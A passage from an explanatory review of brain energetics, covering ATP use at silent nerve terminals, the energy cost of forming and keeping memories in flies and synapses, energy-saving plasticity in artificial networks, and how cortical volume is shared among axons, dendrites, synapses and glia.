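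Age makes the conversion still less certain. Ten days after birth, a rat's neurons are rapidly extending branches and forming synapses. Spines move much less by day 20, total actin in the brain peaks early in development, and the synthesis of lipids and proteins declines with age, all of which suggests that maintenance should use less energy as the animal matures. *Neuronal Actin Remodeling and Its Role in Higher Nervous Activity* (2025) reports that about 73% of the protrusions on the dendrites of mature mice last for more than a year and a half, nearly the animal's whole life. But a stable shape is poor evidence of low energy use, because a spine can last for years while its actin filaments last for 40 seconds.

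The rate of maintenance also varies with signalling. Actin turnover speeds up when neurons become inactive, and actin filaments become more stable after strong stimulation of one type of glutamate receptor. In this respect, measurements from the quiet slices probably overestimate how much energy actin turnover uses in an active brain.

The shares also add up to more than 100%. Ouabain halved the slices' oxygen use in calcium-free fluid, and adding the shares for the cytoskeleton, lipids and proteins brings the total to 115%. The combined uncertainty is about 11 percentage points, so the excess by itself could be chance. But the total is already above 100% even though it omits calcium pumps, the pumps on synaptic vesicles and the leak in mitochondria, which also use energy. Blocking one process probably slows others that depend on it, in which case some energy is counted more than once.

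### The energy use of a silent synapse

Pulido and Ryan studied a much smaller target, the nerve terminals where axons release transmitter. They grew hippocampal neurons from newborn rats in dishes for two to three weeks and silenced them with tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels. To track the ATP in each terminal, they had the neurons produce luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, attached to a synaptic vesicle protein. The enzyme gives off more light when more ATP is present.

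The researchers then replaced the glucose in the fluid with a version that cells can't burn. ATP in the silent terminals began to fall by 5.4% a minute, and about a third was left after 25 minutes. The measured region around each terminal had a volume of about 4.2 cubic micrometres, which holds 3.5 million ATP molecules at a concentration of 1.4 millimolar, so the initial loss was about 3,100 molecules a second.

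This absolute figure is rough. Faria-Pereira and Morais cite other measurements of 2 to 4 millimolar ATP in terminals, which would raise it to between 4,400 and 8,900. *Bioluminescence as a functional tool for visualizing and controlling neuronal activity* (2024) gives about a million ATP molecules per terminal, which would lower it to 900. The shares that Pulido and Ryan then measured don't depend on this conversion.

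They next added ouabain to block the sodium-potassium pump, which they expected to account for a good part of the resting use. It made no measurable difference, as the treated terminals lost 97% as much ATP as untreated ones, with an uncertainty of 6.5 percentage points. Evidently few ions leak into a silent terminal. The result covers only terminals, so it doesn't contradict the large amounts of energy that energy budgets assign to resting potentials across the rest of the neuron.

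Bafilomycin, which blocks the proton pumps on vesicles, reduced the terminals' ATP loss over 25 minutes by 44%. The effect was larger early on, when ATP took 22 minutes instead of 8 to fall by a quarter, which would put the pumps' share of ATP use closer to two thirds.

To find out why a pump that helps fill vesicles keeps working when they are already full, Pulido and Ryan tagged vesicles with a protein that glows more brightly as its surroundings become less acidic. As soon as they blocked the pumps, the vesicles began to lose their acidity, so protons had been escaping all along. The leak was just as fast in neurons genetically modified so that they couldn't release transmitter, which means it wasn't caused by vesicles fusing with the membrane and emptying.

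Pulido and Ryan traced most of the proton leak to the transporter that loads glutamate into vesicles. In neurons with about 80% less of this protein, protons leaked less than half as fast and resting ATP use was 31% lower. When they gave the neurons a transporter for dopamine, which these cells don't make, the leak nearly tripled, and a drug that blocks that transporter removed the increase. They propose that a transporter occasionally changes shape through random thermal motion and lets a proton out without carrying any transmitter in. *Vesicular glutamate transporters are H+-anion exchangers that operate at variable stoichiometry* (2023) supports the idea that glutamate transporters swap protons for glutamate. But its model of a vesicle includes a separate proton leak to keep the acidity steady, so the exact route is still uncertain.

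In an interview for Live Science's *We finally know why the brain uses so much energy*, Ryan said that trillions of these small leaks add up to "quite a large expense", but measurements from cultured terminals suggest that they account for only a small share of a neuron's energy use. If the leak takes 44% of the 3,100 ATP a terminal uses each second, and a cortical neuron has 8,000 terminals, the neuron uses about 11 million ATP a second on it. That is about 0.5% of the signalling energy of a rodent neuron firing four times a second, far too little to explain why silenced brains use so much energy.

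### Evidence from mature tissue

Resting terminals in an adult brain may use much more ATP than those in a dish. Straub, Kunstmann and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring this in adults, in *Presynaptic ATP Decreases During Physiological‐Like Activity in Neurons Tuned for High‐Frequency Transmission*. They used a fluorescent ATP sensor to study large terminals in slices of cerebellum from mice 21 to 120 days old. When they blocked ATP production, the ATP concentration in resting terminals fell by about 15 micromolar a second, compared with about 1.3 in Pulido and Ryan's cultures.

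If ordinary cortical terminals used ATP at the higher rate and the leak still accounted for 44% of it, the leak would come to about 6% of a neuron's signalling energy instead of 0.5%. But Straub and colleagues chose unusually active terminals, which contain many mitochondria, fire about 20 times a second even when the animal is at rest, and can exceed 100 when it senses something. The resting rate was also hard to measure, with median ATP production at 17 micromolar a second in one set of experiments and 4 in another. Production rose at least tenfold during rapid firing, so even these terminals use little energy at rest compared with what they use for intense signalling.

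The experiment didn't separate the vesicle pumps from other uses of ATP, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 44% figure. *Axonal energy metabolism, and the effects in aging and neurodegenerative diseases* (2023) called for tests in mature and aged brains, but direct tests still seem to be missing. Takahashi and colleagues' recordings in sleeping mice can't separate these uses either. Blocking the pumps or the cytoskeleton in a living adult would also disrupt the signalling the experimenter wants to hold steady.

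### Maintenance or readiness

Pulido and Ryan treat the vesicle leak as part of a terminal's basal metabolism, while *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* discusses resting vesicles under the heading of synaptic transmission. This disagreement resembles the one over how to classify the resting potential.

Pulido and Ryan removed all the glucose and stimulated nerve terminals once a minute with a burst of 50 spikes. Ordinary terminals could no longer recycle their vesicles properly after about six bursts. Terminals with less of the glutamate transporter, whose vesicles therefore leaked less, lasted for about eight. If keeping vesicles charged were upkeep in the same sense as renewing the membrane, doing less of it should have made the terminals fail sooner.

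This energy use is therefore better described as readiness to signal than as maintenance. Ryan compares it to a car idling at high revs, which wastes fuel but lets the car pull away at once. He and Pulido suggest that the leak is a side effect of speed, because a transporter that changes shape easily can refill a vesicle quickly but will also sometimes change shape while empty.

Nerve terminals spend energy keeping vesicles ready for release whether or not a signal follows. About a fifth of the terminals in the cultures released no detectable transmitter when the neuron fired, but their vesicles leaked protons just as fast as those of their active neighbours.

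## The energy cost of forming and keeping synapses

Replacing worn-out proteins is maintenance, but at a synapse it also preserves what an animal has learned. The strength of an excitatory synapse depends largely on how many AMPA receptors sit in the receiving membrane, and these receptors have a half-life of about two days. The postsynaptic density, a layer of proteins beneath the membrane, anchors the receptors and passes on their signals. Karbowski (2019), in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, uses an average half-life of 3.67 days for these proteins. At that rate, only about 0.3% of the original molecules would remain after a month. A memory that lasts for years therefore can't depend on particular molecules, and the neuron has to keep replacing them in the same places and in about the same numbers.

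Forming a memory also involves both signalling and maintenance. During signalling, glutamate opens receptors and calcium enters a dendritic spine. The spine then adds receptors and grows. Unlike earlier budgets, Levy and Calvert's audit counted this construction separately from housekeeping.

### Long-term memory in fruit flies

A fruit fly that smells an odour while receiving shocks learns to avoid the odour. Several rounds of training with rest breaks (spaced training) produce long-term memory, which requires the fly to make new proteins. The same rounds without breaks (massed training) produce anaesthesia-resistant memory, which needs no new proteins and fades sooner.

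Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, induced either long-term or anaesthesia-resistant memory in flies, then deprived them of food and water. Flies with long-term memories died an average of 4 hours (19%) earlier than controls, according to Fagan (2005), while those with anaesthesia-resistant memories lived as long as controls. Fagan attributed the earlier deaths to protein synthesis, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the other effects of the spaced training used to induce long-term memory.

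Hungry flies seem to avoid using this energy. Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, starved flies for 21 hours before spaced training and found that they formed only anaesthesia-resistant memory. A drug that blocks protein synthesis weakened the memories of fed flies but not those of starved flies. Slow oscillations in two pairs of dopamine-releasing neurons normally allow long-term memory to form, and starvation had suppressed these oscillations.

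Plaçais and Preat then forced starved flies to form long-term memories by giving these neurons a heat-sensitive channel and warming the flies to 31 °C for a minute after each round of training. These flies survived about 30% less time than trained flies whose neurons stayed inactive, with 36 flies in each group. Activating the neurons had no effect on survival when the flies were not trained, or when they received the odours and shocks separately and so had nothing to learn. Forming the memory therefore seems to have shortened the flies' lives.

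In *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body*, Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues (2017) looked for the extra energy use inside the brain. They studied the mushroom bodies, the fly's main memory centre, which contain about 2,000 neurons on each side. They blocked the mitochondria and measured how fast pyruvate built up, because it builds up faster in cells that were burning more of it. Pyruvate built up faster in the mushroom bodies after spaced training but not after massed training, and the rate did not change in two other brain structures.

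The extra energy use also helps to trigger the memory. Genetically reducing the mitochondria's use of pyruvate in these neurons made long-term memory fail, while increasing it made two rounds of spaced training enough instead of the usual five. Extra energy before training also let fly larvae form protein-dependent memories after less intense training, according to *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases*.

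Results from other insects are mixed. Watrobska and colleagues (2026) cite one study that linked spaced training to lower survival in honeybees and another that found no trade-off in bumblebees between investment in learning and reproductive success.

### From lost hours to joules

None of these experiments measured the energy of a memory in joules. Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023), in *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, inferred it from the survival data:

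energy for the memory ≈ metabolic rate × survival time lost

Girard and colleagues made two estimates of the energy a fly uses to form a long-term memory. A fly uses about 7 microwatts, and forming the memory shortened survival by about 4.5 hours, which gives 110 ± 100 millijoules. Flies also drink about twice as much sugar solution as usual in the hours after spaced training, and the extra sugar contained 42 millijoules on average, with a standard deviation of 160. Girard and colleagues settled on roughly 100 millijoules. They guessed that the association takes about 10 bits to store, which gives 10 millijoules per bit. If the fly stores only the single bit "avoid this odour", the figure is ten times higher.

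Food intake is a poor measure of the energy flies use to form memories. Plaçais and colleagues found that untrained flies also ate much more when their mushroom bodies burned more pyruvate, so appetite can rise without memory formation. *When learning makes the Brain Hungry* (ESPCI Paris, 2026) describes later research in which learning briefly changes how the fly brain perceives the body's energy state, causing hunger that does not reflect a need for food.

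The survival estimate implies that a fly uses 110 millijoules in four hours. To do this, it would have to roughly double the metabolic rate of its whole body, yet trained flies moved around no more than controls. Girard and colleagues suggest measuring the heat that flies give off while learning to check whether they use that much energy.

### What one spine uses

Karbowski estimated at the molecular level how much ATP each step of synaptic plasticity (a lasting change in a synapse's strength) uses in one dendritic spine of the rat cortex. He assumed that transmitter reaches the spine about once a second.

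| Process in one spine | ATP per minute |
|---|---|
| Adding phosphate groups to proteins | 310,000 to 910,000 |
| Moving receptors along the membrane | 8,200 |
| Renewing actin filaments | 8,100 |
| Removing calcium | 6,000 |
| Replacing proteins of the postsynaptic density | 3,700 |
| Other steps | 4,600 |
| All plasticity | 340,000 to 940,000 |
| Fast synaptic transmission, for comparison | 8,400,000 |

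Plasticity therefore uses 4 to 11% as much energy as transmission, or about 1 to 9% of the cortex's total. Most of it goes on phosphorylation, the attachment of phosphate groups, which switches proteins on and off and uses one ATP each time. Karbowski calculated this as:

ATP per minute = N × [(1 − x) × r × M + x × r* × M*]

N (10,000) is the number of proteins in the postsynaptic density, and x (0.1) is the fraction that calcium makes highly active. An ordinary protein has M (5) phosphate sites, each going through r (0.15) cycles a minute. In a highly active protein, M* (1 to 3) sites each go through r* (300) cycles a minute. The ordinary proteins together use only about 7,000 ATP a minute, and the active ones use the rest.

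The estimate thus depends almost entirely on r*, for which Karbowski had data from only one protein, CaMKII. The measured rates for CaMKII range from 60 to 600 a minute, and he applied a middle value to all the active proteins. The fraction x is also uncertain. If x were 30%, plasticity would use 12 to 33% as much energy as transmission. If every protein were fully active, plasticity would use nearly twice as much energy as transmission.

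Estimates of the energy needed to keep a synapse unchanged are much lower. Replacing proteins, renewing actin and moving receptors together use about 20,000 ATP a minute, or 0.2% of the energy used for transmission. Bergmann and colleagues' figures imply that replacing proteins takes more energy, about 4,800 ATP a minute for a single type of protein, largely because they assume far more copies of it. Even so, replacing the proteins that hold a memory seems to take little energy compared with using the synapse. Karbowski left out lipids and microtubules, which he did not consider directly related to plasticity.

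He also modelled how energy use changes over the life of a memory. A synapse in the model moves among a series of weak and strong states, and the deeper states change more slowly. Phosphorylation drives the synapse around loops of states, so it uses energy even when the animal is learning nothing new. Energy use rises during a burst of stimulation and falls soon after it ends, but the memory trace lasts far longer. Keeping a new memory detectable usually added less than 10% to the energy the synapse would have used anyway. Longer memories generally needed proportionally more energy, except when the deeper states changed more slowly, which made memories last longer per unit of energy.

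Karbowski treats the energy that the synapse would have used anyway as the energy needed to keep all earlier memories. This is an interpretation, because the proteins in the model would use the same energy whether or not the synapse's strength recorded anything useful.

### The gap between flies and spines

The estimates for spines are far below 100 millijoules. Girard and colleagues took a rate of 3 million ATP a minute, several times Karbowski's typical figure, and calculated that an hour of increased phosphorylation would use 9 picojoules per synapse. They wrote that even 1,000 such synapses would fall three orders of magnitude short of the estimate from flies. The gap is actually larger, because 1,000 synapses would use 9 nanojoules, about one ten-millionth of 100 millijoules. To use 100 millijoules, about 11 billion synapses would have to change, or nearly 3 million for each neuron in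 the mushroom bodies, compared with Lennie's figure of 17,500 synapses for a human cortical neuron.

*Cooperativity, information gain, and energy cost during early LTP in dendritic spines* (2024) models the early strengthening of synapses and estimates that it uses about 10⁷ kT per stored bit, or roughly half a million ATP molecules. That is about 200 billion times less than 10 millijoules, which makes the gap look even wider.

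If flies really use as much energy as estimated, most of it must therefore go on something other than changing synapses. Girard and colleagues suggest that the brain may replay the experience to consolidate it, or that training may change the fly's behaviour or physiology. They propose teaching flies two associations instead of one. If energy use doubled, synaptic changes would be the likely cause.

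### Choosing which synapses to change

Each change to a synapse may use little energy, but a brain that altered every synapse after every experience would make an enormous number of changes. In *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, van Rossum (2023) counted the changes in artificial networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), a hidden layer of varying size, and 10 outputs. Backpropagation, the standard training method, adjusted the weights after every image to reduce the error, and training continued until the network classified 95% of a separate set of digits correctly.

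Reaching 95% took at least 10⁸ updates to individual weights. Ordinary backpropagation changes every weight after every image, so a network with 100 hidden units, which has about 79,000 weights, makes 10⁸ updates in fewer than 1,300 images.

Nobody knows how the energy needed to change a real synapse depends on the size of the change, so van Rossum used a general formula:

M = sum of |Δw|^α over all weights and training steps

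Here Δw is the change in a weight. If α is 1, energy use depends on the total amount of change, as it might if bigger changes need more protein. If α is 0, every update uses the same energy, whatever its size. The formula treats all synapses as independent and leaves out replay and the energy used for signalling.

Larger networks learned slightly faster but used more energy by both measures. With ten times as many hidden units, the number of updates rose about 5.6-fold and the total change about 2.7-fold. Van Rossum extrapolated to a macaque's primary visual cortex, with 300 billion synapses, and estimated that unrestricted learning would make about 100,000 times more updates than necessary.

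Two restrictions saved most of this energy. The first allowed changes only in the connections into and out of a fixed group of about 60 to 100 hidden neurons, which made the energy used for learning independent of the network's size. The second changed only the weights with the largest proposed updates for each image. Training took a little longer. Combining the two restrictions saved more energy than using either alone. When van Rossum trained a small network for as long as its accuracy kept improving, fixing in advance which weights could change lowered the final accuracy much more than choosing the largest updates each time did.

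Synaptic caching, an earlier method from van Rossum's group, also reduces energy use. Each synapse first stores changes in a temporary form that fades, and makes them permanent only once they add up to a threshold. In the simulations, van Rossum assumed that temporary changes use little energy. Flies do something similar to synaptic caching when they form anaesthesia-resistant memories instead of long-term ones.

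How much a brain would gain from such savings depends on the energy per update. At 9 picojoules each, 10⁸ updates take about 0.9 millijoules, which a 17-watt human brain uses in about 50 microseconds. If a fly really spends 100 millijoules changing 1,000 synapses, each change takes 0.1 millijoules, and 10⁸ of them would take 10 kilojoules, which a human brain uses in ten minutes and a fly would use in 45 years.

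### Energy and the precision of a synapse

A synapse's response varies from one spike to the next, because releasing transmitter is a matter of chance. Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, propose that the available energy limits how reliable a synapse can be. They describe a synapse by the number of sites that can release a vesicle (n), the probability that each does so (p) and the size of the response to one vesicle (q):

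mean = n × p × q

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × q²

A synapse can keep the same mean and vary less if it has more release sites or a higher release probability, but both take energy. Malkin and colleagues compared several possible formulas for this energy and chose:

E = 0.95 × [p ÷ (1 − p)]^¼ + 0.05 × n

The first term represents pumping out calcium, and the second represents replacing vesicles. If a synapse uses its energy as efficiently as possible, precision (the inverse of the variance) rises with the fifth power of E. Doubling the energy would then reduce the variance by a factor of 32, and about 15% more energy would be enough to halve it.

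The model was tested on five published sets of recordings from the visual cortex and hippocampus, made before and after synapses changed strength. Synapses whose strength changed more also tended to gain more precision. A model in which E grew with the size of the change predicted the later variance better than models in which E stayed fixed or variance rose in proportion to the mean.

The recordings measured voltages, so the link to energy is an inference. Malkin and colleagues calculated each synapse's starting E from its mean and variance, in arbitrary units, and the fifth power follows from the formula they chose. Their results are good evidence that plasticity changes precision in a predictable way, but they don't show how much ATP this takes. Padamsey and colleagues provide more direct evidence from food-restricted mice, because they measured both ATP use and the precision of visual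 coding.

### A separate term for memory upkeep

Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency*, gave memory upkeep its own place in an energy budget. They simulated a small piece of cortex and its connections with the thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain, and calculated each neuron's power use as:

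power = b₀ + b₁ × (total input strength) + b₂ × (firing rate) + b₃ × (sum of each input's strength × its firing rate)

At a firing rate of 4 hertz, basic upkeep takes 4% of the energy, memory upkeep 36%, spikes 16% and synaptic transmission 44%.

The network learned from three examples of each digit, then replayed what it had learned during simulated deep sleep. Its accuracy rose from about 60% to 70%. Many strong connections weakened, neurons fired less after the network woke, and calculated power use fell by about 18%. When only connections within the cortex could change during sleep, power use fell by about 10%, although firing rates hardly changed. Most of this saving must therefore come from the terms in the power calculation that depend on synaptic strength.

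The 36% is an assumption based on membrane area. Tonielli and colleagues began with the 40% that earlier budgets assign to housekeeping and resting potentials together. They estimated that 89% of a neuron's membrane is in spines and boutons, so they assigned 89% of the 40% to memory upkeep. But membrane area is a doubtful guide to energy use. The sodium-potassium pump used no measurable energy in Pulido and Ryan's silent terminals, so terminals probably don't use energy for resting potentials in proportion to their area. The 36% is also hundreds of times larger than Karbowski's figures for retaining a synapse imply. Lipids and resting potentials, which his list omits, would have to explain most of the difference.

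### How a stored weight differs

An artificial network's parameters also need physical memory, and writing them to a solid-state drive takes about 0.5 nanojoules per bit, by Girard and colleagues' estimate. But a drive doesn't have to rebuild a stored weight molecule by molecule, and can hold it for long periods with the power off. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, note that ordinary processors have no energy demand comparable to that of maintaining a synapse, so engineers can enlarge networks without the limits that maintenance places on brains.

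If we subtract all cellular maintenance from a brain's energy use before comparing it with a computer, we therefore leave out some of the energy the brain uses for memory. That amount may be small if Karbowski's figures for replacing proteins are right, but no experiment has yet separated the energy a synapse uses to preserve its learned strength from the energy it would need just to stay alive.

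## How brain volume is shared among wiring, synapses and support

Supplying and repairing neurons takes space as well as energy. Laughlin points out that stored fuel would push neurons apart and lengthen the path of their signals. Glia, blood vessels and the wiring itself have the same effect.

### A volume budget for grey matter

Most grey matter is neuropil, the axons, dendrites, synapses and glial branches between the cell bodies. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports that in the human entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, neuropil takes up 86 to 96% of the volume, depending on the layer. Cell bodies take up 1 to 9% and blood vessels 3 to 6%. *3D Analysis of the Synaptic Organization in the Entorhinal Cortex* reports that in one layer of this region, the cell bodies of neurons take up 4.5% of the volume and those of glia 2.6%.

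Many axons are only 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres thick, so measuring how the neuropil is divided requires an electron microscope. Researchers cut the tissue into very thin sections, photograph each one and trace every outline from section to section. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex from 5,019 sections, using software that traced the cells automatically. Surgeons had removed the tissue from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach a damaged area beneath it. The removed tissue looked normal under a light microscope, but her illness or its treatment may have altered its fine structure.

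The table compares this sample with two other sources. Karbowski (2015), in *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization*, averaged published figures for the mouse, rat, rabbit, cat, macaque and human. Korogod, Petersen and Knott (2015), in *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation*, measured mouse neuropil preserved in two ways, with four mice for each.

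| Component | Human sample (Shapson-Coe and colleagues) | Average across species (Karbowski) | Mouse neuropil, frozen (Korogod and colleagues) | Mouse neuropil, chemically fixed (Korogod and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axons | 48% | 39% | 77%, with dendrites | 84%, with dendrites |
| Dendrites | 26%, with spines | 34% | counted with axons | counted with axons |
| Dendritic spines | counted with dendrites | 10% | counted with axons | counted with axons |
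| Glia | 16%, branches only | 12% | 7%, astrocytes only | 14%, astrocytes only |
| Cell bodies | 9% | not listed | not included | not included |
| Blood vessels | 1.5% | 1.4% | not included | not included |
| Space between cells | not included | not listed | 15% | 2.5% |

The two mouse columns differ because the usual chemical preservatives distort the tissue. Korogod and colleagues compared fresh and chemically fixed brains and found that fixation shrank the cortex by about 30%. For every 100 units of original volume, axons and dendrites shrank from about 77 units to 58, and the space between cells shrank from 15 to less than 2, while astrocytes swelled from about 7 to 10. Freezing the tissue under high pressure avoids most of this distortion but only works on tiny pieces. Even the frozen samples may have lost some fluid, since the space between cells measures 18 to 22% of the cortex in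 living rats.

The human percentages leave out the space between cells and the myelin around axons. If that space fills a fifth of living cortex and everything else keeps its proportions, axons take up about 38% of the human sample, dendrites 21%, glial branches 12% and cell bodies 8%. The sample also extends into the white matter, which raises the share of axons.

Shrinkage also inflates measured synapse density by packing the same number of synapses into less space. Korogod and colleagues found 0.87 synapses per cubic micrometre in chemically fixed tissue and 0.63 in frozen tissue. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports 524 million detected synapses in a block that had measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres in the living mouse. Spot checks suggest that the software missed 11% of real synapses and that 4% of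 its detections were false. Correcting for both errors gives about 0.61 synapses per cubic micrometre, close to the figure for frozen tissue.

These blocks are millions of times larger than the samples in older studies, so their averages represent the tissue better. But each block comes from a single individual, so they can't measure variation between people or between mice.

The averages across species are less precise than they look, because Karbowski took some of the figures from measurements and calculated others from lengths and diameters. For example, a cubic millimetre of cat visual cortex contains about 3.9 kilometres of axon and 0.39 kilometres of dendrite. If axons are 0.3 micrometres thick and dendrites 1 micrometre, a metre of dendrite has 11 times the volume of a metre of axon, so dendrites take up 31% of the tissue and axons 28%. *The fractal brain* similarly reports that axons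 make up two thirds of the total length of all branches in one layer of the mouse cortex, and dendrites only a tenth.

Karbowski found no significant trend in any component's share as cortical grey matter increases from 0.12 cubic centimetres in the mouse to 572 in the human. The evidence is thin, because he had axon figures for only four species, none of them primates, and his estimate for human dendrites is 35% give or take 24 points. Shapson-Coe and colleagues fill part of the gap with a human sample in which axons account for 48%, close to the 47% Karbowski lists for rats and rabbits.

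Much of the wiring in a piece of cortex comes from neurons outside it. *Digital Reconstruction of the Neuro-Glia-Vascular Architecture* describes a computer model of the young rat's cortex in which the branches of local neurons filled only about 33% of the neuropil. In measurements of real tissue, axons and dendrites together fill about 82%, and the paper attributes the difference to fibres that enter from outside the modelled region.

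### Why wiring might fill three fifths of the space

In *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002) asked how much of the neuropil should be "wire", meaning axons and dendrites. They counted boutons, spine heads, glia and the space between cells as non-wire.

If every axon in a piece of cortex became thicker, signals would travel faster, because an axon without myelin conducts signals at a speed proportional to the square root of its diameter. But thicker axons take up more room, which moves everything further apart and makes every axon longer. Thickening very thin axons reduces the delay because the gain in speed outweighs the extra length, but beyond a certain thickness, further thickening increases the delay.

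To find that point, let d be the axons' diameter and v the volume of the tissue, both relative to their real values, and let φ₀ be the share of wire in the real tissue. The volume of wire grows with the square of its diameter and with its length, and length grows with the cube root of the tissue's volume. The non-wire volume stays the same. This gives:

v = d² × φ₀ × v^⅓ + (1 − φ₀)

delay = v^⅓ ÷ d^½

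If φ is the share of wire after the change, v equals (1 − φ₀) ÷ (1 − φ). Eliminating d and v leaves:

delay⁴ is proportional to 1 ÷ [φ × (1 − φ)^⅔]

The delay is shortest when φ × (1 − φ)^⅔ is largest, which happens when axons and dendrites together fill three fifths of the space (φ = 3/5). If axon delays are held constant, signals in dendrites fade least at the same fraction, because the distance a signal can travel along a dendrite before fading also grows with the square root of its diameter.

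The same equations also limit the number of synapses. Adding synapses pushes the wires apart, so the wires have to become thicker to keep signals equally fast, which takes up more room. The number of synapses that can fit without slowing or weakening signals is again greatest when wiring fills three fifths of the volume. Chklovskii and Stevens (1999) had already reached about 60% in *Wiring Optimization in the Brain* by maximizing the number of synapses per neuron. If the cortex is at this limit, it can't keep adding synapses to store new memories without removing others or slowing some signals.

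To simplify the calculation, the model assumes that wires run equally in all directions, take direct routes and keep the same electrical properties when their thickness changes. If wires make detours around objects of fixed size, the best share for wire is somewhat below 60%. The model also excludes cell bodies and blood vessels, which take up about 16% and 1% of the volume of the mouse cortex. When these are included, the measured share of wire is 50% if cell bodies count as non-wire and 66% if they count as wire.

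To test the prediction, Chklovskii and colleagues classified 4,837 outlines in electron micrographs from two mice. They took four samples from each of three regions, each sample only about 16 cubic micrometres. Wire filled 59% of the neuropil in the visual cortex, 62% in the olfactory cortex and 54% in the hippocampus, averaging 58.5%.

Chemical fixation probably inflated these figures. Korogod and colleagues found that the share of axons and dendrites in mice was about 9% lower in frozen tissue than in fixed tissue. Reducing 58.5% by the same proportion gives 53%, which is further from the prediction but hardly changes the delay. Under the formula, the delay is less than 1% above the minimum at 50% or 70% wire, and only 3 to 5% above it at 40% or 80%. A cortex could therefore come close to the shortest delay even if evolution had not precisely adjusted its share of wire.

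The number of synapses is more sensitive than the delay to the proportion of wire. If boutons and spines fill a fifth of the neuropil, tissue with 50% or 70% wire has room for about 10% fewer synapses than the optimum at the same speed. Tissue with 53% wire has room for about 4% fewer. The synapse count is better evidence for an efficient layout than the delay is, although Chklovskii and colleagues acknowledge that evolution may have optimised something else and produced these values as a side effect.

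Karbowski tested the idea in a model where the shares of glia and capillaries could also change. Minimising delay gave an unrealistic cortex with no glia or capillaries. Minimising the volume of wire, or maximising the share of spines while penalising large ones, gave results much closer to real tissue. Chklovskii and colleagues avoided the unrealistic result by holding all the non-wire volume constant, so their argument can explain how thick the wires should be for a given amount of support, but not how much support a cortex needs.

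It can also be used to estimate how much glia slow signals. If glia fill 10% of the neuropil and wire fills 60%, removing all the glia without changing axon thickness would shorten the wires by about 4%. Signals would arrive about 4% sooner, but the tissue could no longer recycle its transmitter properly.

### Why white matter grows faster than grey matter

The ideal share of wire is different in white matter, because a myelinated axon's conduction speed is proportional to its diameter rather than to the square root of its diameter. Thickening the axons also makes them longer, but the gain in speed always at least offsets the extra length. By this reasoning, the ideal share of wire approaches 100%, which is consistent with white matter being mostly axons and their insulation.

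White matter also takes up a larger share of larger brains. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) describes a survey of 59 mammal species in which white matter volume rose as grey matter volume to the power 1.23. At that rate, a brain with ten times as much grey matter would have about 17 times as much white matter. White matter volume is less than 7% of grey matter volume in the smallest insect-eating mammals, about 77% in middle-aged humans and nearly 80% in whales and elephants.

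The reason is mostly geometric. The cortex is a thin sheet, and the axons that connect distant parts of it run through the volume underneath. A larger sheet has more of these axons, and each axon is longer.

A rough calculation gives an exponent close to the measured 1.23. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, the cortex is 0.8 millimetres thick in mice and about 3 in elephants, while cortical mass differs by a factor of 10,000. Cortical area therefore grows roughly as cortical volume to the power 0.86. If the same number of equally thick axons leave each square millimetre, and their length grows with the cube root of cortical volume, their total volume grows with an exponent of 0.86 + 0.33, or about 1.19. These axons are also slightly thicker on average in larger brains, which would bring the result closer to 1.23.

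Brains can reduce this growth by connecting fewer neurons over long distances. Werbos and Wack report that white matter grows with the number of neurons to the power 1.08 in primates and 2.01 in rodents, so doubling the neurons would roughly double a primate's white matter but quadruple a rodent's. They attribute the difference to folding, which brings parts of the primate cortex closer together, and to the smaller fraction of primate neurons that have long-range axons. These exponents relate white matter to the number of neurons rather than to the volume of grey matter, so they are not comparable with 1.23.

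### What a thicker axon provides

The optic nerve is convenient for studying the space and energy that axons need, because its axons all carry signals from the eye to the brain. The book chapter *Why a Bigger Brain?* summarises work from 2009 and 2012 in which Perge and colleagues examined the thickness of axons and the mitochondria inside them. An axon's diameter rises in direct proportion to its firing rate. For a given length, its volume grows with the square of its diameter, so an axon that fires twice as fast takes up four times as much space.

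Mitochondria fill about the same fraction of an axon's volume whatever its thickness. An axon with four times the volume therefore contains about four times the volume of mitochondria and can presumably make about four times as much ATP. Mitochondrial volume indicates how much ATP an axon can make, which may be more than it uses at any moment.

In the nerve cells that send signals from the guinea pig's eye, doubling the firing rate quadruples the axon's volume and mitochondria but less than doubles the information it carries, because each spike carries fewer bits when the average firing rate is higher. Two thin axons take up half as much space as one thick axon firing twice as fast as either, and can carry more information as long as their messages don't overlap.

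*Why a Bigger Brain?* concludes that brains should send only the information they need, at the lowest acceptable rate, over the shortest possible wires. Some signals have to arrive quickly or in large amounts, so a brain still needs some thick axons. But a thick axon's share of a nerve's volume is much larger than its share of the information the nerve carries. The rule also can't be used to work out how much information a given volume of grey matter handles, because the measurements come from axons that carry signals over a distance.

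### How many glia there are

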